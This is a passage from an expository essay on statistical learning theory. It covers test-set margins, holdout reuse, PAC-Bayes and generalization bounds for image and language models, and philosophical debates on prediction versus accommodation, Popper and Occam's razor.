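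For any class with more than 40 theories, the test's margin of 0.086 is smaller than the margin that counting theories gives with all 1,000 people. For the neural network with 1,000 weights, counting required about 4.4 million people for a margin of 0.1, whereas a test requires 370, plus however many the learner uses to choose a theory.

The test half is a sample of the people outside the first half, so the margin applies only to them. In a population of a million, only about one pair in a thousand includes someone from the first half, so the theory's probability in the whole population can differ from its probability among the people outside the first half by at most about 0.001. The difference is larger in the village with twenty jobs. A learner who meets the baker and chooses "everyone is a baker" will see the theory fail for the next person. Its score of 0 is correct for the other 19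 villagers but too low by 1/20 for the whole village.

To get the small margin, the learner has to choose a theory using less data. With a million theories and all 1,000 people, the highest-scoring theory's true probability is less than 0.27 below the best theory's. With 500 people, this guarantee weakens to 0.37. The learner also loses the 250,000 pairs, out of 499,500, that have one member in each half. In the sparse network, where 1,000 people have about 50 friendships among them, each half contains only about 12 friendships, and the other 25 or so connect people in different halves.

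Swapping the halves uses each person once for choosing and once for testing. The learner then has two theories, each scored on people who did not influence its choice, and a margin of 0.094 holds for both. But learners usually want to use a third theory, chosen with all 1,000 people, which neither test covers. Cross-validation repeats the procedure with more parts, testing on one part at a time and choosing with the rest. Gorriz points out that the resulting scores are not independent, because the groups used for choosing overlap, so more parts do not necessarily provide more evidence. In his simulations of small samples from mixed populations, dividing the data sometimes increased the uncertainty, because some parts contained too few members of the rarer groups. Scoring on the full sample and correcting for the choice then gave tighter limits that were still valid, though this advantage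 disappeared with larger samples.

### Using the test half more than once

If the learner changes the theory after seeing its test score and tests it again on the same half of the data, that half has influenced the choice and the selection effect returns. Seldin notes in a textbook heading that what matters about a test set is how it is used, not what it is called.

Reuse does more damage when the learner finds out more from each test. Suppose the learner finds out only whether a theory passes, meaning that its scores on the two halves differ by at most 0.1. The first theory tested depends only on the first half of the data. The second can also depend on the result of the first test, so there are two possibilities for it, then four for the third, and so on. Twenty tests could therefore involve any of about a million theories, and the union bound has to cover them all. But if the learner stops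 at the first failure, there is only one possible theory at each step, because every earlier theory must have passed.

| Use of the test half | Theories to count | Error bound |
|---|---|---|
| One theory | 1 | 0.086 |
| 20 finalists chosen beforehand | 20 | 0.12 |
| 20 tests in turn, pass or fail | 1 million | 0.19 |
| 20 tests in turn, exact scores | about 10⁹⁷ | 0.67 |
| 1,000 tests in turn, stopping at the first failure | 1,000 | 0.15 |
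| 1,000 tests in turn, stopping at the third failure | 167 million | 0.21 |
| 1,000 tests in turn, pass or fail, without stopping | about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | vacuous |

After testing ends, the learner can look at the exact scores, because the margin covers every theory that could have been tested.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues developed a practical method along these lines in *The Reusable Holdout* (2015). A program compares each theory's scores on the first half and the test half. If they are close, it reports the score from the first half, which the learner already knows. If they are not, it reports the test score with random noise added, so that no answer depends much on any one person in the test half. The program allows only a limited number of such disagreements.

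### When a few people determine the theory

A learner can sometimes get much of the benefit of fresh data without setting any aside. If a small part of the sample completely determines the chosen theory, the rest can serve as a test. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) describes this idea, called sample compression, which Littlestone and Warmuth introduced in 1986.

For example, the smallest rectangle that contains everyone labelled "medium build" depends on at most four people, one for each side. The learner can test it on the other 996. Because the learner did not choose the four people in advance, the union bound has to cover all 41 billion ways to choose four people from 1,000. Even so, the formula that Bazinet and colleagues use gives a margin of 0.13 for 1,000 independent cases, compared with 0.52 from the VC bound.

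### How well a class fits random labels

VC dimension describes a class on the cases where it can produce the most patterns. Rademacher complexity describes it on cases like the learner's own, by measuring how well it can fit random labels. Toss a fair coin for each of m cases, and find the theory whose truth values match the coins most often. If it matches in a share a of the cases, its fit is 2a − 1, which is 0 for a theory that matches half the coins and 1 for a perfect match. The Rademacher complexity R is the best theory's average fit over all coin tosses and all samples of m cases. With ±1 for heads and tails, and for true and false,

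R = average of max over h of (1/m) × (σ₁h(x₁) + … + σₘh(xₘ))

where σᵢ is the coin for case i and h(xᵢ) is the truth value of theory h in that case. For independent cases, with probability at least 1 − δ,

largest gap ≤ R + √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) )

The proof again uses an imaginary second sample, and the coin flips determine which cases to swap between the two samples. If the class has only one theory, R is 0 and the formula becomes the bound for a fixed theory. If the class shatters every sample, R is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

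R can be small even when d is huge. The class of all first-order theories about "follows" and groups of four people has a d of 3,044, and with 1,000 people both counting and Theorem 2 give vacuous bounds. But if nobody follows themselves and only one pair in ten thousand has a link, as in the sparse network, then 99.94% of groups of four contain no links. On 250 groups, almost every theory is true throughout or false throughout, so the best it can do is match whichever side of the coin came up more often. This gives an R of about 0.05 and a margin of 0.14. The margin also applies to the score over all groups of four in the sample, by the same averaging over lists that Kuželka and colleagues use. This margin is still too wide to help with rules about the few people who have links.

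A learner who does not know the population does not know R, but can estimate it by tossing a coin for each case in the sample. Using this estimate roughly triples the second term of the formula, which would bring the margin for 250 independent groups to about 0.32. The learner also has to find the theory that best fits the coin tosses, which can take as much computation as the original search.

### Choosing a distribution over theories

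Dividing the risk unequally failed for real-valued constants, because almost every single constant has a weight of zero. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid the problem by applying to a whole range of constants at once. Before seeing the data, the learner picks a probability distribution P over the theories, called the prior. After seeing the data, the learner picks another distribution, Q, and uses a theory drawn at random from it. For m independent fragments, the version that Bazinet and colleagues state guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every Q at once, that

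average true probability ≥ average score − √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m) )

Both averages are over theories h drawn from Q. The divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over the same distribution. It is zero if Q equals P, so a learner who ignores the data and keeps P incurs no penalty for choosing. It grows as Q concentrates on theories that had low probability under P.

For the age theories, let P spread t evenly from 0 to 128 years. If Q spreads it evenly from 30 to 31, then Q is 128 times as dense as P there, so the divergence is ln 128 ≈ 4.9. With m = 500, the margin is 0.11. Narrowing Q to a hundredth of a year raises the margin to 0.13, and concentrating Q on a single real value of t would make the divergence infinite. In this class, the guarantee for the average also applies to the single theory "everyone is over 30". That theory holds whenever "everyone is over 30.5"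 does, so its true probability is at least the average for thresholds from 30 to 31.

If Q puts all its probability on one theory h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)). If the prior probability of a theory whose description takes L bits is 2⁻ᴸ, the divergence is L ln 2, and the formula becomes the description-length bound with ln(2√m/δ) in place of ln(2/δ). This change raises the margin for the 52-bit rule about friends of smokers from 0.20 to 0.21.

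The choice of prior matters a great deal when data are scarce. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) considers prompts, the written instructions given to language models. Their class is finite but so large that an uninformative prior can make the bound vacuous. For instance, if a prompt has 20 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000, counting all the prompts gives a margin of 1.05 with 100 test questions. A prior that gave each token of the chosen prompt a probability of 1/10 would reduce the margin to 0.50.

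### Theories represented by neural networks

For common types of neural network, the VC dimension grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights times the number of layers. Many networks have far more weights than training cases, so their VC bounds are vacuous, yet these networks often do well on new cases.

In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed that tightening the constants in these bounds would not be enough. They took the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which show ten kinds of object, and replaced the labels with random ones. Standard networks fit the random labels perfectly, although nothing can predict new random labels better than chance. With the correct labels, the same networks classified most new images correctly. The class of networks and the amount of data were the same in both experiments, so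 a bound that depends only on these has to be wide enough to cover the error on random labels. Rademacher complexity does not help, because it measures how well a class can fit random labels, and these networks fit them perfectly.

A bound can still be small if it depends on which network the learner chose. In the same year, Dziugaite and Roy used PAC-Bayes in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more weights than training cases. They trained a network with about 470,000 weights on 55,000 images to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They then replaced each weight with a normal distribution and adjusted the distributions to minimize the bound. When small changes to the weights hardly affect the network's outputs, the distributions can be wide, which keeps the divergence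 from the prior low. The bound on the error rate was about 16%, and the actual rate was about 3%. Both figures are for the network with weights drawn at random from these distributions, not the originally trained one.

Nagarajan and Kolter then argued, in *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning* (2019), that uniform bounds can fail even if the class contains only the theories that the learner would choose on typical samples. For example, suppose a population of a billion people consists entirely of pairs of twins. The learner samples 1,000 people, lists their twins and chooses the theory "nobody is on this list". If fragments are single people, the theory scores 1 unless the sample includes a pair of twins, which happens about once in 2,000 samples. Its true probability is 0.999999, so the gap between its score and its probability is usually one in a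 million.

However, the sample could just as easily have been the 1,000 twins. The learner would then have listed the people in the actual sample, so the class must include the theory that nobody is on that list. This theory scores 0 on the actual sample, although its true probability is also 0.999999. The largest gap over the class is therefore almost 1 on nearly every sample, even though the chosen theory's gap is almost always tiny.

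Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a network trained to tell apart points on two concentric spheres. They used the training data to construct an equally typical data set on which the network was almost always wrong, even though it did well on new points. Their argument applies to bounds that cover errors in both directions. In the example with twins, the misleading theories all score too low, so a bound on overestimates alone could still be small. But the proofs behind the VC bounds treat both directions alike.

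### Recent bounds for image classifiers

Bazinet and colleagues obtain bounds for a trained network without changing it. They train a second network that is easier to bound and count how often the two disagree on images not used to train either one. The original network's error rate can't exceed the second's plus the rate at which the two disagree. The new images don't need labels, because disagreement depends only on the two networks' outputs.

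For a CIFAR-10 network with a test error of 5.8%, this guarantees an error rate of at most 17.4% with 99% confidence. The second network learned from a random part of the training data and was tested on the rest, so the result relies on held-out data. Using PAC-Bayes for the second network instead gives a limit of 28.1%, and using a short description of its weights gives 35.1%. Even those two methods began by training on at least half of the data, and the second network changed little afterwards. The older methods that apply to the original network gave far worse limits, including about 4 × 10²¹ percent for one based on the sizes of the weights.

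If the roughly 9,000 images used to count disagreements have labels, as CIFAR-10 images do, the learner can test the original network on them directly. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a limit of about 7.4%. The method is therefore most useful when new cases are plentiful but labelling them is expensive.

*Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) also uses unlabelled images, but bases its bound on how well a network's internal representation separates the classes. It guarantees that the trained network itself has an error rate of at most 13.0% on CIFAR-10 and 2.6% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For a simpler type of network, the bound on CIFAR-10 was above 95%, while the actual error rate was 44%.

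### Recent bounds for language models

A language model predicts the next token in a text, and its loss is lower the more probability it gives to the correct token. The loss is measured here in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) bounds this loss for the Pythia models, a family of open language models. In the paper's worked example, the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and is trained on 20 tokens for each weight. When each weight is stored in three bits, the loss is at most about 1.8 nats per token above the training loss of around 2 nats. The total is about 3.8 nats, compared with about 11 for random guessing. A loss of 3.8 nats corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 1/45, while a random guess gives it 1/50,000.

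This guarantee covers a compressed and slightly smoothed version of the model. It allows the next token at each position in the training texts to vary, but not the words before it, so it does not bound the loss on new documents. Finzi and colleagues note that earlier bounds for whole documents required compressing models more than a hundredfold, which severely damaged their performance. *Requential Coding* (2026) compresses models using training data that models generate themselves. Its bounds are tighter than those from storing each weight in four bits, and they tighten further as models grow.

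A non-vacuous bound can still be very loose. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives a bound based on the number of internal features a model uses instead of its number of weights. For GPT-2 Small, the bound on the loss is 14.8 bits per token, only slightly better than the 15.6 bits for random guessing, while the measured loss is 7.4. For the larger Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.6 bits, compared with 18.0 for guessing and a measured loss of 6.4.

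Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, bound a language model's accuracy on new problems. They start from Qwen3.5-4B, which has four billion weights, and train it further on problems whose answers a program can check. The bound needs to count only the bits that describe the change to the model. To keep that count small, they first train a large change, then teach the same skills to a version with only 3,984 adjustable numbers, each with five possible values.

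For mathematics, describing the change to the model takes 7,726 bits and there are 456,285 problems, so the description-length formula gives a margin of about 0.077. Estimating the accuracy from 4,096 problems, with 64 randomly generated answers to each, adds about 0.03. For database queries, the change takes slightly more bits, but there are 2.5 million problems, so the total margin is only 0.06. Across four subjects, the guaranteed accuracy is 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy.

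The guarantee applies to the compressed model on new problems from the same source as the training problems. It requires the original model to be fixed independently of the data. If the original model's earlier training included some of the same problems, the learner did not fix the class before seeing the sample.

Fresh data would again give a smaller margin. Each training run used at most 12,800 different problems (200 batches of 64), so most of the mathematics problems could have been used for testing. Testing on 4,096 of them would give a margin of about 2 points. Zhu and colleagues prove such a result for test problems from a different source, and it does not depend on the number of bits.

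*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) notes that a test gives the same guarantee to a thousand-bit change as to a million-bit one if their test errors are equal. This is an advantage for a learner who only needs an estimate. But a bound that depends on the number of bits can also help explain why a model that learned from limited data does well on new cases.

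### Neural networks on a single graph

Most of these bounds assume independent cases. When a neural network makes predictions about people in one social network, it isn't obvious how to define its true error rate. *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* (Vasileiou, Jegelka and colleagues, 2025) describes several definitions. One is the error rate when each case is a new graph together with a person drawn from it, and another is the error rate when the graph stays the same and only the people are drawn independently.

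Another option is to apply a neural network to fragments. A network that outputs true or false for each fragment has a true probability like any other theory, so a test on 500 new people gives the same margin of 0.086 for pairs, however many weights the network has. The drawback is that the network uses only the relations inside each fragment, whereas graph neural networks normally also use information from a person's neighbours.

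## Does evidence used to choose a theory also support it?

Two researchers have the same sample of 1,000 people and report the same theory about pairs, which scores 0.90. The first wrote the theory down before seeing the data and considered no other. The second chose it from a class of a million because it scored best. At 95% confidence, the guaranteed bound on the gap between the theory's score and its true probability is 0.061 for the first researcher and 0.13 for the second. The first can therefore conclude that the true probability is at least 0.84, and the second only that it is at least 0.77. But the actual gap is the same for both, since the score and the true probability are the same. It isn't obvious whether the second researcher has weaker evidence or has the same evidence and less right to rely on it.

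### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science call this the problem of prediction and accommodation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), early writers called a consequence of a theory a prediction if nobody had verified it when the theory was built, and an accommodation if somebody had. Predictivism is the view that evidence confirms a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it. Later writers, including Elie Zahar and John Worrall, cared less about when an observation was made than about whether anyone used it to build the theory. On their view, an old observation that nobody used in this way can still support the theory as a prediction would.

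*An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* (Dellsén, 2025) describes a range of positions. At one end, Ronald Giere holds that only predicted data support a theory. At the other, John Maynard Keynes and Colin Howson hold that it doesn't matter whether the data were predicted or the theory was chosen to fit them.

Worrall thinks it matters whether evidence was used to choose a theory. He argues that any core idea can be built into a system that fits the evidence (quoted in Votsis, *Objectivity in Confirmation*). If fitting the evidence were enough for support, the evidence could never favour one core idea over another.

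*State of the field* (Douglas and Magnus, 2013) compares three scientists: one who predicts a result, one who accommodates it, and one who accommodates it but claims to have predicted it. The third seems to claim more support than she has, which makes sense only if accommodation gives less support than prediction. The researcher who chose from a million theories would likewise overstate the support by hiding the other 999,999 and reporting a margin of 0.061.

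Deborah Mayo argues that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one that it would probably have failed if it were false. Take the claim that the theory holds in more than 80% of pairs. If the first researcher's theory held in only 80%, it would score 0.90 or more on at most one sample in 22,000, so the test is severe. If all of the second researcher's theories held in only 80%, the same formula would allow an average of up to 45 of them to score that well on each sample, so there is no assurance that the search would have exposed a false claim. Mayo does not consider using the data to choose a theory a fault in itself, because some ways of doing so leave the test severe.

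Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, reach a similar view with a different argument. They suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting, which is fitting the accidents of a sample along with its real patterns. The second researcher guards against this with the wider margin. But a reader can check that margin only if they know which theories the researcher might have chosen, and researchers often don't know this themselves. A reader can assess a successful prediction without this knowledge. In the earlier example of a test on 500 people kept in reserve, the margin was 0.086 regardless of how the learner had found the theory.

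### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians hold that rational belief in a hypothesis depends on how probable it was before the data (the prior) and how probable it makes the data (the likelihood). On this view, rational belief does not depend on how many other hypotheses somebody tried.

Suppose a property belongs to either 90% or 50% of a large population, and 18 of 20 sampled people have it. This result is about 1,574 times as probable if the true figure is 90% as it is if the figure is 50%. Someone who thought the two figures equally likely before seeing the sample should now be 99.9% sure that the higher one is correct. Someone who gave the higher figure a prior probability of one in a thousand should be only 61% sure. Neither probability changes if the person also looked at 999 unrelated properties.

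On this view, the two researchers should agree if their priors agree. We may still trust the first more, because people who commit to a single theory usually had a reason to expect it to hold, whereas few of a million candidates can have been likely in advance. The fact that someone searched is therefore evidence about the prior. A Bayesian can likewise say that the dishonest scientist misleads us about how plausible the theory looked beforehand.

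I think this reply is correct, but it depends heavily on the prior. In the earlier example of 1,000 properties that each belonged to half the population, the best of them reached 18 out of 20 on 18% of samples. A Bayesian who had given each property an even chance of belonging to 90% of the population rather than half would then be 99.9% sure, wrongly, that the best one belonged to 90%. A more careful Bayesian would also be unsure how common such properties are, and would learn from the other 999 scores that they are rare. The results of the search are therefore relevant after all, as evidence about the prior.

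The Occam's razor bound partly reconciles the two positions. If the researcher assigned a theory half of the total weight in advance, its margin is 0.066, even with a million other theories in the class. The less weight a theory had before the data, the wider its margin, however many theories the researcher looked at. Unlike a Bayesian's conclusion, this guarantee holds even if the weights reflect bad guesses.

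### How much the class could have accommodated

Learning theory shows that the extreme form of predictivism is wrong. Suppose a learner looks at the ages of the 1,000 people, sees that the youngest is 18, and proposes "everyone is at least 18". This theory is a pure accommodation, since the learner read it straight off the data. With fragments of one person, it scores 1. It could fail for more than 0.3% of the population only if the sample had missed everyone in the youngest 0.3%, and the chance of that is below 5%. With 95% confidence, then, the theory holds for at least 99.7% of people. A theory fixed in advance that held for all 1,000 people would have the same guarantee, so using the evidence to build the theory does not weaken the guarantee in this case.

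The earlier theory that everyone has one of the combinations of properties found in the sample would also score 1 here, but it would hold for only 0.1% of the million people in that example. Although both theories fit the same 1,000 people perfectly, a list can fit any pattern of true and false, whereas a minimum age can fit very few.

A narrower version of Worrall's objection still holds. Every sample has a youngest member, so some minimum age will always fit. The data therefore don't support the general idea that minimum ages are an important feature of this population, even though they support the specific claim that everyone is at least 18.

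In *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory*, Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009) stress that a learner can use every observation to find a rule and still have a guarantee about the rule's future accuracy, without further data. The guarantee depends on the VC dimension of the class of rules the learner chooses from. If the class can fit any sample, a good fit was certain in advance and so is not a reason to trust the chosen rule.

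### Popper's measure and VC dimension

This resembles Karl Popper's view that a scientific theory must risk refutation by observation. Popper also proposed measuring that risk by the theory's dimension, which is the largest number d such that no d observations could refute it. A "theory" here, such as "some straight line separates the two groups", corresponds to a whole hypothesis class.

For Popper's dimension to be d, the class must fit every pattern on *every* set of d cases. The VC dimension needs only *one* such set, so Popper's dimension can never exceed it.

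Corfield and colleagues illustrate the difference with the claim that a flat surface can separate women from men when we plot weight, height and waist size in three dimensions. The VC dimension is 4, but Popper's dimension is only 2, because three observations can refute the claim. Suppose we find a woman of 60 kg, 160 cm and 80 cm, a man of 70 kg, 170 cm and 90 cm, and a woman of 80 kg, 180 cm and 100 cm. These three points lie on a line with the man in the middle, so no flat surface separates the women from the man.

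Such exact alignments don't occur in real measurements, so Corfield and colleagues consider the charitable reading that Popper was merely imprecise. With slightly inexact observations, the two measures agree for flat surfaces, but for the rectangles that define "medium build", Popper's dimension is still 2 and the VC dimension is 4. If three people are each taller and heavier than the one before, any rectangle that contains the first and third also contains the second, even if we measure them a little inaccurately.

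The gap between the two dimensions can be infinite. The class of theories of the form sin(αx) > 0 has infinite VC dimension, but observations of four people whose values of x are exactly 1, 2, 3 and 4 can refute every theory in it. The pattern "true, true, false, true" is impossible because the first three answers force α to lie between π/3 and π/2, give or take full turns, and sin(4α) is negative there. Popper's dimension is therefore at most 3. Popper regarded sine curves as simple, partly because he linked falsifiability to the number of adjustable parameters.

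VC dimension is the right measure for error bounds, because a class can have a small Popper dimension and still allow no guarantee that holds for every population. Popper's measure may be more useful for a scientist who can choose what to observe. Corfield and colleagues suggest that Popper was really interested in this kind of scientist, who looks for cases likely to refute a theory, whereas the learner in VC theory takes whatever cases arrive. This difference also explains why the two measures respond differently when a theory is extended to new kinds of case. The theory becomes easier to refute in Popper's sense, because there are more places to look for a counterexample. The VC dimension can only stay the same or rise, because there are more sets of cases that the class might shatter.

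Popper refused to say that passing tests makes a theory more probable. Corfield and colleagues point out that he therefore cannot explain why we rely on astronomers' predictions of the next eclipse. They think learning theory might have satisfied him, because it assigns a theory a probable accuracy without assigning a probability that the theory is true.

### A reply to the problem of induction

The problem of induction is how to justify conclusions about cases we have not seen. Induction, unlike valid deduction, can lead from truths to a falsehood. In *Precis of "Reliable Reasoning"*, Harman and Kulkarni (2009) propose to ask how reliably a method of inference leads to correct conclusions. They reject the idea that we justify our methods by adjusting them and our beliefs until they fit together, because the results people reach this way are fragile.

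Vapnik and Chervonenkis had already given an answer for one method, which Harman and Kulkarni call enumerative induction. The method is to choose, from a set of rules, one that makes the fewest mistakes on the data. If the set is unrestricted, the method permits any conclusion about new cases, since for each one some rule fits the data and implies it. If the set has finite VC dimension, Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theorem gives the guarantee of reliability that Harman and Kulkarni are looking for.

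In *Reliable Reasoning*, their review of the book that the précis summarises, Kelly and Mayo-Wilson object that learning theory is a theory of accurate prediction, not of finding true theories. With few observations, the method may choose a simpler rule even if the learner knows that it is false, because it predicts better. They also reject the book's suggestion that learning theory gives us reason to think we are not brains in vats. A suitable brain-in-a-vat hypothesis predicts exactly the same experiences as ordinary science, so no amount of data could distinguish between them.

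The objection about truth is weaker against the bounds on first-order theories, because these bounds concern how often a theory holds. A theory that holds in 99.99% of pairs is strictly false of the population, but one can accept this and still use the bound.

Their other objection is that the guarantee covers only the population from which the sample came. A rule might predict lung cancer well from nicotine-stained clothes, but it would fail if a government made everyone wash their clothes, because the policy would change the population. A learner who acts on a theory can cause the same kind of change.

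*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg 2023) lists random sampling among the conditions that anyone who accepts the guarantees must also accept. A sequel with the same main title (Sterkenburg 2026) compares it to the traditional assumption that nature is uniform. For a fixed population, the assumption is weaker than this comparison suggests. A researcher with a complete list of members can make it true by drawing names at random, without supposing that the members resemble one another. But the researcher must still rely on experience to trust that the draw is random, and any conclusion about next year's population requires next year to resemble this one. A sceptic about induction can therefore still ask what justifies the assumption, although it is now a much smaller one.

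### What the theory justifies about simplicity

Many textbooks present these results as support for Occam's razor. Sterkenburg defends a limited version of this claim. The guarantees require a class with a finite VC dimension and are stronger when the dimension is smaller, so a learner who wants them has a reason to choose a simple class.

The argument does not show that simple theories are more likely to be true, or even that an individual theory can be simple in the relevant sense. A small class of complicated theories, like Shalizi's enormously complicated rules, has guarantees as good as those of a small class of short ones. Sterkenburg replies that VC dimension is still a reasonable measure of a class's simplicity, and that it does not change when we describe the theories in another language. He admits that the argument is incomplete, because on its own it would recommend a class with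 only one theory, which would leave nothing to learn. The learner also needs to use what they already know about the subject to choose a class large enough to contain a good theory.

In the sequel, Sterkenburg considers learners who don't know how large a class they need. They can order classes by VC dimension and choose the theory with the best result after subtracting the margin for its class, a method called structural risk minimization. John Norton has argued that such a preference for simplicity is only a stand-in for facts about the subject, and works only where those facts hold. Sterkenburg answers that the preference is a good bet even for someone with no opinion about those facts.

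He imagines 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. Apart from a constant, the margin for the largest class alone is √((100 + ln(1/δ))/m). With the ordered method, the margin for the class with dimension d is √((d + ln 100 + ln(1/δ))/m), where ln 100 ≈ 4.6 is the price of keeping all 100 classes open. At 95% confidence, the comparison is:

| Class that contains the best theory | Margin compared with using only the largest class |
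|---|---|
| d = 1 | 71% smaller |
| d = 25 | 44% smaller |
| d = 100 | 2% larger |

The learner gains a lot if a simple class turns out to be good enough and loses very little otherwise. I think this answers Norton, but it justifies less than people usually want from Occam's razor. It is a reason to put the classes in some order, but the mathematics gives no reason to prefer any particular order. A learner who put the most complicated-looking theories in the smallest classes would have equally valid guarantees.

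### From the method to the particular theory

These guarantees describe what a method does over many possible samples, but the researchers want to know about one theory on one sample. Sterkenburg points out that applying the guarantees to a single case takes an extra step of reasoning, and mentions two candidates. We can follow Ronald Fisher and reason that either the score is close to the true probability or something rare has happened, and dismiss the second possibility. Or we can follow Jerzy Neyman and adopt a policy of acting as if the score is close to the true probability, knowing that this will mislead us on at most 5% of samples.

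Neither step is safe if we know something else about the sample. In the village with twenty different jobs, the theory "everyone is a baker" has a gap of only 0.05 with 95% probability. But a learner who has just met the baker, and knows that no two villagers share a job, can work out that the gap on this sample is 0.95. This happens on only one sample in twenty, so the 95% guarantee is correct, but it is useless to a learner who knows they have that sample.

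The method must also be fixed before the sample is drawn. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober raised the puzzle, for a related statistical method, that someone who has seen the data can always describe a class that contains only the chosen theory. Sterkenburg answers that before the sample was drawn, nothing made it likely that this particular theory would score well.

This suggests an answer to the question about the two researchers. Suppose a million researchers each fix a different theory in advance and test it on the same sample. Each can use a margin of 0.061. But if a journal publishes only the theory with the best score, its readers need the margin of 0.13, even though the paper's author considered only one theory. The second researcher can also use 0.061 after learning that the first had announced the same theory before the sample was drawn, provided the second would have heard about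 it whatever its score. The sample is equally good evidence for everyone, but a theory can come to people's attention in different ways, and they can correct for that only if they know how it reached them.

### Which class to start from

Pedro Domingos objected in 1999 that learning theory gives no way to choose the class. A learner who picks a small class will do well if it happens to contain a theory that fits the data, but that is a matter of luck. Sterkenburg agrees that no class is right for every subject. He defends the guarantees by drawing on a philosophical tradition that includes Charles Sanders Peirce. In this tradition, inquiry always starts from beliefs that we do not currently doubt, and we need only improve on them sensibly, not justify them from nothing. Learning theory shows how to make such improvements, though it does not supply the initial beliefs.

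The objection is more serious for finding a good theory than for estimating how good it is. A learner with a badly chosen class of a million theories will not find a good one, but will learn that the class is bad. If the best score is 0.55, then with 95% confidence every theory in the class has a true probability below 0.69. Sterkenburg recommends starting again with a new class in such a case. That is sound advice, but the new class will depend on the data, so the learner will need a fresh sample or a wider margin.
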